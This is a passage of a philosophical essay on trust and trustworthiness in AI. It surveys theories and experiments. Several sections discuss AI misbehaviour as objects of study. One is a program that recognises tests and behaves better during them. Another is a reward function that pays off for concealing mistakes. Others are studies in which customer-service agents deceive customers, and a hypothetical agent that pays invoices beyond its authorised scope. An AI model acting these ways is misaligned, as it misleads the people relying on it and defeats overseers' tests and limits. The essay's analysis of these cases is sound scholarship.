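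His next premise is that a trustee must be capable of betrayal, and that AI can disappoint people but not betray them. He discusses Tavani's story about a robot chauffeur, Johnny, which refuses to drive through a red light although the passenger's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The passenger feels let down, but Tavani himself admits that accusing Johnny of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no freedom to do anything else.

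Ryan attributes the difference between betrayal and disappointment to the trustee's motives. On what he calls affective theories, such as Baier's and Jones's early one, the trustee must act out of good will and be moved by the trust. On normative theories, the trustee must be able to understand what it ought to do, and people must be able to hold it responsible if it doesn't. Ryan argues that AI fails the first test because nothing matters to something without feelings, and the second because it can't bear moral responsibility.

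This leaves what Ryan calls the rational account, on which to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you are relying on them to do, roughly as Gambetta thought. AI meets all the account's conditions, but Ryan thinks it describes only reliance, not trust. He concludes that people can rely on AI but that any trust in it is misplaced.

The conclusion depends most heavily on this last premise. If trusting were only predicting, someone could accept everything Ryan says about feelings and responsibility and still think it fitting to trust a machine. Ryan supports the premise with Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, and so is reliable but not trustworthy. He also borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about whether someone is reliable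 but may reasonably differ about whether to trust him, and that former enemies who sign a peace treaty may have to trust each other despite a terrible record.

These are good reasons to think that trusting someone involves more than predicting their behavior from their record, but they don't show that the extra element must be good will or a capacity to take the blame. On Hawley's view, for example, trustworthy people keep their commitments, whatever their motive. If a theory can require more than predictability without requiring the right feelings, Ryan's three kinds of theory aren't the only ones possible, and a machine might satisfy one that he hasn't considered.

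Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for specific tasks, because in 2020 he thought general AI was still speculative. A chatbot that can help with a tax return, a love letter and a computer program doesn't fit this description well. But his premises about feeling and responsibility depend little on how many tasks a system can perform, so if they are true of a tumour detector, they may also be true of the chatbot.

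Ryan also worries that if people call AI trustworthy, they may come to think of machines as human, and companies may use the machines' apparent independence to avoid responsibility. Some philosophers have argued that it is unfair to blame developers for what a learning machine does, since they don't fully control it. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the faulty software had made its own decision. He is surely right about the manufacturer. But his worries are reasons to be careful about calling machines trustworthy. They don't bear on whether it is fitting to trust the car, just as the harm a getaway driver does is no evidence that she will drive off without the robber.

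### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp think that theories like Baier's and Potter's are too closely modelled on human beings. They say that some self-driving cars are trustworthy and others aren't, and that this would remain true if we found out that no car had a will or a character. They propose that to be trustworthy to do something is to have a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations to do it. Someone is trustworthy without qualification if they come close enough to this ideal for the obligations that matter in the conversation. A doctor's patients and the people who run her hospital may care about different obligations, so they may reach different verdicts about her without using "trustworthy" in different senses.

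When Simion and Kelp say that a machine has obligations, they mean only that there are things it is supposed to do because it has functions. Some of these functions come from its designer's intentions. Others, which they call etiological, come from the past success of things of the same kind. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited the animals that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife has the function of cutting both because its designer intended it to cut and because earlier knives cut successfully.

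Simion and Kelp's main example relies mostly on the second kind of function. Suppose that a program for diagnosing cancer can't recognise the simplest and most common tumours, because its designers left this ability out. If its obligations came only from its design, it would be just as trustworthy as a rival program that finds these tumours, since both work exactly as designed. On this view, if the designers had included a line of code that made the program crash whenever it was shown a common tumour, it would fulfil an obligation every time it crashed. Simion and Kelp raise this as a problem for extending Hawley's theory to machines by treating a machine's design as its commitments.

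Their own answer is that programs of this kind continue to exist because they find tumours. Finding tumours is therefore the program's etiological function, and this function overrides the design when the two conflict. The program that misses common tumours is failing to do what it is supposed to do, so its rival is more trustworthy.

The account also gives a rationale for lists like the European one. A property belongs on the list for a kind of system if systems of that kind need it to fulfil their obligations. Simion and Kelp think a program that scores loan applications should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances. They think a diagnostic program needn't be particularly explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. This may not follow, since a patient's doctor might understand the explanation well enough to notice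 a mistake.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer about tumours works only if there were earlier programs. The first cancer-detecting program had no predecessors whose success could give it an etiological function, so if its designers forgot about common tumours, it still met every obligation it had. Simion and Kelp could say that it belonged to an older kind, such as diagnostic instruments, but then its trustworthiness would depend on how we choose to classify it. This matters for AI because developers often build systems to do things no machine has done before.

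### The recommender and the gang member

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that functions can generate obligations but asks which functions count. A cancer-detecting program's function is to represent something accurately. One such program, he notes, predicts from a bladder tumour's appearance whether the disease is likely to spread, more reliably than doctors can with ordinary tools. But the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching so that the company can sell advertising. Researchers have linked this function to the system's tendency to recommend videos that promote conspiracy theories.

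If every function counts, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy if it keeps people watching as well as possible, which Carter thinks is plainly wrong. If only functions of accurate representation count, the recommender is no longer trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs, because its function is to produce useful code rather than to represent anything accurately. Carter sees no good reason to class AlphaCode with the recommender.

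Kelp and Simion (2024), replying to critics in *Trustworthy AI*, allow every function to count. They say that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a murder his boss ordered. The murder is appalling, but it counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms may require us to change the recommender or stop using it, but on their view these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

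The comparison is convincing only from the boss's point of view. The gang member may be trustworthy for his boss, but it would be a terrible mistake for his victim to trust him. Similarly, the recommender may be trustworthy for YouTube, which counts on it to hold people's attention, but not for a viewer who counts on it to suggest something worth her time. Jones defines trustworthiness relative to a trustor, so her definition easily accounts for this difference. Kelp and Simion can agree that the recommender isn't trustworthy to do what the viewer wants. But on their account, she has no more reason to complain about it than about a toaster, since neither has the function of suggesting good videos.

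According to Kelp and Simion, Rune Nyrup raises the same worry as Carter but offers a different source of obligations. Nyrup thinks that a machine that takes over a humanlike role in a social practice acquires obligations from the norms that should govern that role. We might then judge a recommender by the standards of a good librarian, who doesn't recommend increasingly lurid books to keep a reader in the library. Kelp and Simion object that many machines, including those in factories, have taken over human roles, and that applying moral norms to all of them is implausible. They add that the practice a recommender belongs to may exist only to supply watchable videos. Nyrup suggests defining social practices so that they must benefit everyone or help people hold each other to account, but Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender might then not be taking part in a social practice.

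Nyrup's proposal still explains the viewer's complaint better. A viewer who follows a recommendation relies on it much as she would rely on a librarian's, whereas a welding robot replaces a human welder without anyone asking it for advice. But the proposal needs an independent account of what recommenders ought to do, which is what people disagree about in the case of YouTube.

### Complaining to the kettle

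Another critic, Dong-yong Choi, doubts that having a function gives a machine any obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation is conditional. A satnav that nobody installs in a car never guides anyone, but it hasn't failed to do what it should, because it is supposed to guide people only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This explains the unused satnav, but it doesn't show that the "should" that applies to satnavs is the one that matters to trust.

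Baier's test suggests that it isn't fitting to trust a machine, since a lock should keep burglars out but a faulty one betrays nobody. Fei Song objects that if machines can be trustworthy on Kelp and Simion's account, they must also be able to betray us. Kelp and Simion reply that this may not be so strange. They think that when we trust someone, rather than merely rely on him, we expect something of him in the sense of thinking he ought to do it, as well as predicting that he will. Machines ought to fulfil their functions, so we can expect things of them in both senses.

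They add that if nobody could trust a machine, most of us would be mistaken when we say we trust our own well-maintained car and distrust our neighbour's old wreck. They also question the test, because people who say "In God we trust" may believe that God is incapable of betraying anyone.

The point about God is good, and suggests that a trustee may not need to be capable of betrayal. The point about cars is weaker, because philosophers who separate trust from reliance already know that people use "trust" loosely. But the argument about expectations seems to confuse two kinds of "ought". A kettle ought to boil water, and someone whose new kettle doesn't can fairly complain to the shop, but it would be odd to complain to the kettle. The norm that comes from the kettle's function gives her a grievance against a person or a company, not against the kettle.

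Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes Philip Nickel's view that we trust a medical program when we give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose. On this view, our expectation is about the program, but we blame its designers if the program fails. Viehoff thinks a critic could answer that if we blame the designers, we should say that they are also the ones we trust, and that we only rely on the program.

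Other philosophers think we can trust a whole network of people and machines. Buechner and Tavani suggest that someone who buys at an online auction trusts a network that includes staff, other users and software. Ryan replies that the buyer relies on eBay's website to work and trusts the company to deal with fraud. Song proposes that we can trust a network if its human members have good will and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network could still treat some people unjustly, as in systemic racism, even if every person in it meant well and every machine worked. Their objection is right about Song's proposal, but it doesn't affect Ryan's point. When a patient trusts a hospital that uses AI, the hospital can be trustworthy or untrustworthy in the ordinary way, and we can ask separately whether its software works.

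Kelp and Simion have one more argument against theories that rule out trustworthy machines. They say that programs already diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and that people who don't trust these programs will miss the benefits. They conclude that we need an account on which such trust can be rational. But the benefits of trusting a program don't make it worthy of trust, any more than the offer of £1,000 made the spaniel dangerous. The benefits would be more relevant if we were asking which concept of trust to adopt.

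### Trusting by not asking

The concept of trust could be wide enough to cover objects such as ropes. On C. Thi Nguyen's theory, as Viehoff explains it, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. The trustor immediately accepts that it will do what she is relying on it to do, and tends to dismiss doubts about whether she should. A climber can trust her rope in this way, and a walker can trust the ground. Nguyen thinks the purpose of trust is to let us make other people and things part of our agency, since we would get very little done if we kept checking everything we depend on. In Viehoff's example, a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something stronger than disappointment, though probably not betrayal, because she was using the bow almost as part of herself.

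Nguyen's theory distinguishes trust from reliance in a new way. It implies that if Kant's neighbours had stopped wondering whether he would be on time, they would have trusted him, and Baier's explanation of why they didn't would be wrong. Viehoff also mentions Gordon's argument that people sometimes seem to trust someone while still monitoring him. On Nguyen's view, they would only be relying on him.

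Nguyen's theory easily explains how people can trust machines, but it is less clear when such trust is fitting. Suppose it is fitting to trust a rope if the rope deserves not to be questioned. How much checking it deserves seems to depend on what happens if it breaks, so the same rope might be trustworthy for tying up a rowing boat and untrustworthy for climbing a cliff. Gambetta's account has the same difficulty. A defender of Nguyen could avoid it by saying trust in the rope is fitting if the rope will hold, and the height of the cliff affects only whether it is wise to check. But then a trustworthy rope is just a reliable one, even though trusting it involves an attitude that merely relying on it does not.

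### Whether to widen the concept

Viehoff treats the choice between narrow and wide concepts of trust as a practical one, like astronomers' 2006 decision to define "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. He asks how well each concept separates trust from reliance, explains cooperation, makes sense of our feelings when trust fails, and accounts for distrust. He thinks neither would clearly be better if everybody used the same concept and knew which one it was. The narrow concept is more useful between people because it distinguishes neighbours who set their clocks by Kant's walks from people to whom he had made a promise. The wide one is more useful with technology, where it matters whether someone is monitoring a machine or has stopped thinking about it.

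People don't all use the same concept of trustworthiness. Critics such as Ryan fear that someone who calls a chatbot trustworthy in the wide sense will expect good will from it, or blame it for mistakes that its makers should answer for. Viehoff thinks they exaggerate this danger, and cites evidence that people who are willing to judge AI in terms of trust are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He adds that if people did get confused, we could teach them the wide concept instead of trying to stop them from calling machines trustworthy.

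He also thinks that the critics have overlooked a drawback of the narrow concept. If it makes no sense to trust a machine, it makes no sense to distrust one either. A woman who suspects that an app is working against her interests can then say only that she would prefer not to rely on it, though she may have to. Viehoff thinks being able to distrust technology is especially valuable when large companies build it, few people understand it, and many have to use it. Public distrust might also push designers to do better, much as therapeutic trust encourages a teenager to.

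This is an advantage, but perhaps a small one, because the woman could distrust the company that makes the app, and the company can do something about it. The wide concept would help her more if she didn't know who made or controlled the app. Viehoff says that a feeling of distrust might be useful whether or not it is fitting. His argument therefore gives us a reason to talk about trusting and distrusting machines, but doesn't establish which machines deserve either.

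Zanotti and colleagues also want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI". They are answering the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European expert group and then called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" on the grounds that only humans can be trustworthy. They think he wrongly assumes that trust in machines has to be modelled on trust in people. They propose separate notions of trustworthiness for people and for AI. In both, the trustor is vulnerable and the trustee must be reliable, but reliability isn't enough. A trustworthy person also has something like good will or moral obligations, while a trustworthy AI system also has ethically important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They don't extend the idea to lifts and thermostats, which have much less autonomy and don't make decisions with such large effects on people's lives.

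Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests, some of these programs have done as well as human specialists or better. But some perform significantly worse on dark skin, and tests can fail to reveal this fault if the images used for training and testing included too few patients with dark skin. They conclude that we need a word that means more than good performance.

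For a patient with dark skin, however, the fault is one of reliability, because the program is less likely to diagnose her correctly. A high average score conceals this. For a patient with pale skin, the program may work very well. Its unfairness to other people is a strong reason for the hospital not to use it, but doesn't make her diagnosis less accurate. If the program is untrustworthy for her too, as Zanotti and colleagues' notion seems to imply, then "trustworthy" means something like "acceptable to use". It is sensible for regulators to care about that, but the word would then mean one thing for machines and another for people, and it would be misleading to infer the second from the first.

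### What a good record is evidence of

In their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) also treat trust as reliance plus an extra factor, and describe two ways to justify relying on a system's outputs. Supporters of transparency want to reveal the system's inner workings so that people can understand why it gives its answers. Supporters of computational reliabilism accept that nobody may be able to follow those workings. They look instead for signs that the system tends to produce valid results, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific uses of computers.

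Both approaches concern evidence, which can mislead us about machines as it did about the reformed burglar and the thief with glowing references. A new diagnostic program might deserve trust because it works very well, but if nobody has tested it, nobody is yet justified in trusting it.

When people do test a system, they usually want to know how it will behave in ordinary use. The skin cancer programs show that results can fail to carry over because the test cases are unrepresentative, which developers can deal with by testing on a wider range of patients. It is harder to know what to conclude if a system can recognise that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The army officer had a similar problem with Trifonov, whose record of repayment came entirely from years when he stood to gain by repaying.

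A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that developers think it 50% likely that an assistant program never leaks its users' private information. If it does have this fault, it leaks something in 10% of ordinary sessions. They run 50 tests and it passes all of them. A faulty program that couldn't tell tests from ordinary sessions would have only a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of doing this, or about 0.5%. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the program is safe rises from 50% to

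0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 99.5%.

Suppose instead that a faulty program would recognise nine tests out of ten and never leak in those. It would then leak in only 1% of tests, and its chance of passing all 50 would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Passing all 50 tests would therefore raise the probability that the program is safe to only about 62%. The developers would need more than 500 tests without a failure to be as confident as they were before. A faulty program that recognised every test would always pass, so no number of tests could raise the probability above 50%.

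Developers in this position could try to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or check samples of what the program does once people are using it. Transparency also becomes more valuable, because someone who understood how the program worked might find the fault without waiting for a leak. Computational reliabilists can use the program's record too, but only if they know whether the program could detect testing while it built up that record.

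On Simion and Kelp's account, a program is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to do what it is supposed to do. A program that protects people's information only during tests lacks that disposition, however good its results. Developers who had no reason to suspect this might still be justified in trusting it. The difference between how the program behaves in tests and in use matters even more if Nguyen is right that trusting it means no longer checking it, because people would then need to know how it behaves when nobody is checking.

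## Whether a machine can respond to being trusted

A program can do everything that Simion and Kelp think its functions oblige it to do, whether or not anyone is counting on it. In this respect it would be like the driver who keeps his promises out of pride. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), the philosopher Pepijn Al says he thinks such a program can't be trustworthy. He draws on Jones and Thomas Simpson, who both ask what people need the concept of trust for, and concludes that it helps them manage their vulnerability to one another. Trust can do this only if trustees respond to it. He argues that narrow AI systems can't, so we should rely on them and keep our trust for people who can.

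### Why a car can't be trustworthy

*Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al's blog post about the article, compares a friend with a car. When a woman trusts a friend with a secret, she lets him know that she is counting on him. If he is trustworthy, this gives him an extra reason to keep the secret, though not necessarily a decisive one, so trusting him makes him less likely to repeat it. Planning a long journey doesn't make a car less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube doesn't make it recommend better videos. If the woman blames her friend for telling the secret, he may be more careful next time, but blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn has no effect on the next route.

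Some people object that we trust animals and institutions as well as human beings, so we might trust machines too. Al replies that a dog can respond to trust, and that a hospital can too, through the people who work there. He adds that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust wouldn't be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care.

This last claim is hard to accept, since a patient who chooses that hospital has dealt with her vulnerability very well. Al could say that her choice protected her and that her trust added nothing once she was there. But this shows only that responsiveness is one of several things that can make it safe to depend on someone. His argument explains why people tell each other "I'm counting on you" better than it shows that nobody deserves trust unless those words would move them.

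### Whether language models are like cars

Al's argument doesn't depend on the range of tasks a system can perform, which is what "narrow" usually describes. He allows that dogs can respond to trust, though a sheepdog can do only a few jobs, and a program that could do thousands might still not respond to it. Whether his conclusion covers today's language-model agents, which can do things such as send emails and pay bills, therefore depends on whether trusting them affects what they do.

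A machine might be able to respond to being trusted. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks an AI agent to check 200 invoices, and mentions that she will pay them tonight without looking at them again. Her words are part of the agent's input, so they could affect how thoroughly it checks. If she doesn't tell the agent her plan, her reliance can't have this effect, but the same is true of a human bookkeeper.

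A machine isn't trustworthy just because expressions of trust affect its behaviour. Someone could program a voice-operated lamp to brighten whenever anybody said "I'm counting on you", and nobody would call it trustworthy. Hardin, Pettit and Jones would disagree about what the lamp lacks.

Hardin would say that the treasurer's agent has no interest in staying on good terms with anyone. If it keeps no record of her from one conversation to the next, it also has no relationship to protect, like a mechanic who will never see his customer again. The company that sells the agent does want her to renew her subscription, so the company is a more likely trustee on Hardin's account. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, think mutual trust in Hardin's sense would be impossible with AI unless someone could prove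 that the machine consciously benefited from being trusted.

Developers could give an agent something like a stake in the relationship by rewarding it when users return. But this might not help the treasurer, because the agent might learn to please her rather than find mistakes. A dishonest mechanic can similarly keep a customer who never notices the false charges.

On Pettit's 1995 account, the agent would have to want the treasurer's good opinion and realise that it could lose that opinion. A program can produce the sentence "Thank you for your confidence in me", but this is hardly evidence that it wants anything. Pettit's later theory with McGeer requires only the capacity to recognise someone's reliance as a reason and act on it, not a desire for esteem.

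Jones would similarly require the agent to be competent with invoices, to recognise that the treasurer is counting on it and roughly what for, and to treat this as a compelling reason to check the invoices properly. A good language model could probably explain what the treasurer is relying on it to do. It is much less clear whether the model can treat anything as a reason. Ryan would say no, because he thinks nothing matters to something without feelings. Others might say that an agent treats a consideration as a reason if the consideration guides its actions in the right way across many situations. Jones's definition doesn't settle this, because she wrote it for people, who plainly act for reasons.

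### Rewarding a machine with esteem

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, takes up Pettit's distinction between trustworthiness and trust-responsiveness. He doubts anyone can design a machine to become loyal, virtuous or prudent, but thinks engineers might build one that responds to trust the way a person who wants esteem does. He rejects the easier method of giving robots faces that people tend to trust, because this would only make them look trustworthy.

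His proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The standard description of such a problem has five parts:

- the states that the world can be in
- the actions available to the program
- the probability that an action in one state will lead to another state
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function, which fixes how much reward the program receives at each step

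Chen would build other people's esteem into the reward function. In his example, a program scores loan applications, and the lenders who rely on it rate it much as guests rate hotels. Economists and government agencies could rate it too, and ratings from people who are themselves held in high esteem could count for more. Chen gives no formula, but a weighted average would be a simple choice:

*r* = (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

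where *e*₁ is the first person's rating and *w*₁ is the weight it receives. Suppose a respected lender with a weight of 3 gives the program 8 out of 10, a small lender with a weight of 1 gives it 6, and an agency with a weight of 2 gives it 4. The reward is then (24 + 6 + 8)/6, or about 6.3. Alternatively, the program could work out a suitable reward function by observing how a trustworthy human credit scorer behaves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

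These ratings measure what people think of the program, not whether they rely on it. A lender who checks every score and a lender who relies on the scores entirely might give the same rating, and the program would receive the same reward. The program would respond to trust only if it also had information about who was relying on it and if that reliance affected what earned a good rating. Chen's list of raters also leaves out the borrowers, who have much to lose from a wrong score. Even if borrowers could rate the program, his weighting would give less weight to ratings from people whom others look down on.

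Chen mentions in a footnote that a program may exploit loopholes in its reward function, and says that all AI researchers face this problem. The problem is especially serious when the reward is esteem, because esteem depends on what people notice. Suppose the program could admit a mistake and earn a rating of 4, or conceal it and earn 9 if nobody finds out and 0 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of discovery, concealment earns 9(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 4 whenever *q* is below about 56%. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) cites research showing that training on human feedback can in fact teach language models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

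One might also object that Chen's program would be responding to reward rather than to trust. Jones tests a frightened trustee by removing the threat, and the equivalent test for the program is to stop the ratings. A program that has finished its training will probably carry on as before, because it doesn't need further rewards to do what it has learned. The frightened man, by contrast, behaves well only while he expects punishment. The program is more like a child whose parents praised her for being dependable until she no longer needed the praise. Dogs also learn from treats, so if Al thinks dogs can be trustworthy, he can't object to reward as such.

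Passing this test would show only that the program no longer needs ratings. It might have learned to give weight to people's dependence on it, or it might have picked up a habit that usually earned good ratings, such as sounding confident. We could tell the difference only by looking at cases where the habit would let down the person relying on it.

Chen says that responding to trust requires being consciously aware that someone is counting on you. He argues that a program with the right history and a connection to the outside world could have rudimentary mental states, because some of its internal states would be about things in the world. But even if a program has internal states about bank statements, it doesn't follow that it is aware that anyone is relying on it.

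### Language models in the trust game

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, as trustees in the trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, which the experimenters tripled, and the trustee could return any of the points it then had. The researchers collected more than 600 one-off games from each model and compared them with an earlier experiment with 82 women.

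In one-off games, the models returned 23% to 32% of their points, and the women returned 17%. When the players knew they would meet for six rounds, the women returned twice as much in the first round (34%), as Hardin would expect. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only 17% to 21%.

A generous trustee may not be a responsive one, so a better test is how the models reacted to the amount the trustor sent. In the six-round games, the women returned about 3% more when the trustor sent 10% more. The increase was about 1% for Claude and 0.3% for Bard, and ChatGPT-4 showed no significant increase. In another version, where the roll of a die could end the game early, Bard returned less to trustors who had sent more.

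Instructions about character had a much bigger effect. Claude returned nothing in one-off games when the researchers told it to play selfishly, and all three models returned between 37% and 50% when told to play unselfishly. Changing the character affected the results at least twice as much as changing the model. It would be risky to depend on a trustee that a single word could change so much, though a human actor would also behave differently if a director asked him to play a villain.

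These results are weak evidence about trust because each model played both roles, in batches of 30 one-off games, so no separate person or program was relying on it. All three models are also long out of date.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied 20 newer models, including GPT-5.2, but mainly asked them to predict what other trustees would do. A model saw the results of five games and predicted what fraction the next trustee would return. The researchers used its answer to generate five new games, showed it those, and repeated the process 30 times. Five games are too few to determine the next answer, so over many rounds the predictions drift towards the model's initial expectation. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human average of about 37%. GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns.

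A model that expects other trustees to be honest may not be honest itself, so Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to play the trustee. They could predict its choices better from its expectations of other trustees than by assuming every rate of return was equally likely, but hardly better than from the human results. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4.1 has a distinctive disposition.

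They also varied the description of the trustor. GPT-4.1's expected return was about 18% for a trustor who was neither warm nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only warm, and 45% for one who was both. If it treated real users this way, it could do less for someone cold and disorganised than for a charming expert, even if the first person depended on it more. Jones allows that how much someone's reliance counts can depend on who they are, but charm seems a poor reason to count it more.

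### Trusting customers and dishonest agents

An experiment with 18 recent models comes closer to ordinary reliance. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, each model acted as a customer-service agent for a company that was reluctant to give customers what it owed them, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model could work out what the customer was owed. They then gave it a business reason to deny this, without telling it to lie. Another program played the customer, who began with high, medium or low trust in the agent, which affected how often the customer checked its claims.

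On average, the agents made false claims about 24% to 25% of the time, however much the customer trusted them. When the researchers told them to deny what the customer was owed and give a false explanation, the rate was about 69%. Trust did affect whether false claims succeeded. Among the 11 models that made them most readily, about 18% succeeded with distrustful customers, compared with 58% with trusting ones.

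The researchers never told the agents how much the customer trusted them. An agent could only guess from whether the customer challenged it. Since a trustee can't respond to trust it doesn't know about, the results don't show that the agents were indifferent to trust.

GPT-5.5 made no false claims in any of the scored cases, even when instructed to. That is a good reason to rely on it for honest answers about refunds, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to being trusted, since a model that never lies can't lie less to people who trust it. The agents also had both an employer and a customer counting on them. Like Jones's spy, an agent can't satisfy both when the employer wants it to deceive the customer. It might refuse because the customer is relying on it or because it never makes false claims to anyone.

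In *LH-Deception* (2025), average deception rates ranged from about 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a version of DeepSeek V3, and a simulated supervisor trusted models less if they deceived more. This suggests that deception reduces trust in a model, but it isn't evidence that being trusted makes a model more honest.

### An experiment that changes only the reliance

A better experiment would give a model the same task every time and change only what it learns about someone's reliance on it. *Context Over Content* (2026) used a similar design to test models that grade work. It added one sentence about the grades' consequences, such as permanent shutdown after low scores, and kept everything else the same.

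For trust, the task could be checking the treasurer's invoices. The researchers would plant some overcharges and give the agent a reason to hurry, so that checking thoroughly meant giving up something else. They could then vary three facts about the treasurer's reliance on the agent.

| What varies | Reliance version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she states her reliance | She says she will pay tonight on the basis of the agent's check | She says something equally long about how she files invoices |
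| Whether she chose to rely on the agent | She could have used an accountant but picked the agent | A computer assigned the job at random |
| Whether relying on it could cost her anything | The charity can't recover an overpayment | Suppliers refund every overpayment |

Combining these gives eight versions. If the agent finds more overcharges when the treasurer chose to rely on it than when a computer assigned it the job, the result would resemble Cox and Deck's finding with human trustees. An agent that gains nothing from the job can't easily be repaying a favour.

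The researchers would need further comparisons, because an agent might be more careful about irrecoverable payments just because they matter more, whoever is relying on it. To test this, they could keep the possible loss the same and tell half the agents that an accountant will check everything again. They should also include a version in which the treasurer only says "Please check these very carefully". If this works as well as telling the agent that she is relying on it, the agent may be treating her statement of reliance as an instruction.

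Varying what she relies on it for would help. If she says she needs the dates to be right because a late claim would lose the charity a grant, a responsive agent should check them more carefully. If she later says she has applied for a different grant and the dates no longer matter, it should stop giving them extra attention.

Experimenters can run a model far more often than they can recruit people, so they could detect quite small effects. Suppose an agent misses an overcharge in 30% of runs without reliance and 25% with it. Researchers would need about 1,250 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance.

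Even a clear result would not show why the agent was more careful. People often write about taking extra care when others are counting on them, and a language model trained on their writing might reproduce the pattern without treating anyone's reliance as a reason to be careful. A negative result could be misleading too, because the agent might already be checking as well as it can.

Researchers might learn more by looking inside the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes a small pilot that used a tool to translate a model's internal states into words it might be about to produce. In one of the two models tested, the researchers could detect a difference between entitled and unentitled customers before the model answered. They warn that this doesn't reveal what the model believes or what causes its answers.

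One could look for a similar difference between cases where a treasurer is relying on the agent and cases where she isn't, then alter that difference to see whether the agent checks less thoroughly. If it did, we would know that information about her reliance was guiding its behaviour. On the view that reasons are considerations that guide behaviour in the right way, this would be fairly good evidence of responsiveness. Ryan would reply that information can guide a system even if nothing matters to it.

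### An agent that exceeds its authority

Suppose a company tests a new agent before release and shelves it because it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. When asked only to check invoices, for instance, the agent sometimes pays them too. Baier illustrated this kind of failure with the babysitter who paints the nursery purple. Anyone who gives an agent a complicated task has to leave some decisions to it and count on it not to make decisions that aren't its to make.

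The tests would be evidence that it isn't fitting to trust the agent to respect limits of this kind, but they wouldn't show whether the agent was unresponsive to being trusted. It may have failed to recognise where its authority ended, which would be a failure of competence. It may have recognised the limits but given more weight to finishing the task. It might even have been responding to someone's reliance on it to finish the task, but at the expense of other things they were counting on it for.

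These explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions might be enough for a model that misunderstood its limits, but not for one that understood and ignored them. To help distinguish the two, researchers could run an experiment like the one with the invoices, telling some models that people are relying on them to finish and others that people are relying on them to stop and ask. If only the first statement had any effect, the problem would be that the model responds to people relying on it to finish but not to people relying on it to stop and ask.

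The company's decision to shelve the agent could be a response to being trusted. Its managers may have held the agent back because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, or because people were counting on the company not to release an unsafe product. Hardin could count a wish to keep customers as a reason to trust the company, while Jones would ask whether anyone there cared that those customers depended on it.

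### The people behind the machine

Al thinks we should trust the developers of AI systems, and the people and institutions that use them, because our trust and blame can affect what they do. Chen allows for this view and suggests that if we can't ask machines to be loyal, virtuous or prudent, we can ask the companies and researchers who make them to be.

The difficulty is that the developers don't know most of the people who depend on them. When the treasurer tells the agent at midnight that she is relying on it, nobody at the company reads her message. But an engineer who designs a bridge doesn't know who will cross it either, and she can still check her calculations because people will be counting on her work. Similarly, a developer who knows that customers will leave an agent to check invoices can test it on long lists before selling it. He is then responding to the reliance he expects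 from people like the treasurer, even though he can't respond to her message.

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, call AI systems themselves "trustworthy", but understand such a system as part of a larger institution. They want an account that doesn't restrict trustworthiness to full moral agents or extend it to mere tools. They discuss only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for good or bad treatment, such as a loan or a prison sentence. On their view, a trustworthy system of this kind is competent, responds to the morally important facts about the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both.

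Being responsive to morally important facts is different from being responsive to trust. A bank's system might take into account that an applicant missed payments while she was in hospital, but not whether she is counting on the bank. The two could overlap if her dependence is itself morally important, for example because she will lose her home if the bank misjudges her application.

The demand for public evidence resembles Jones's idea that richly trustworthy people let others know what to count on them for. But it may be fitting to trust a bank that makes excellent decisions in secret, even though its customers have no good reason to trust it. The account is also oddly limited to decisions about who qualifies for what. The treasurer's agent makes no such decisions, so Purves and colleagues would have to say that it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, even if it misses many overcharges.

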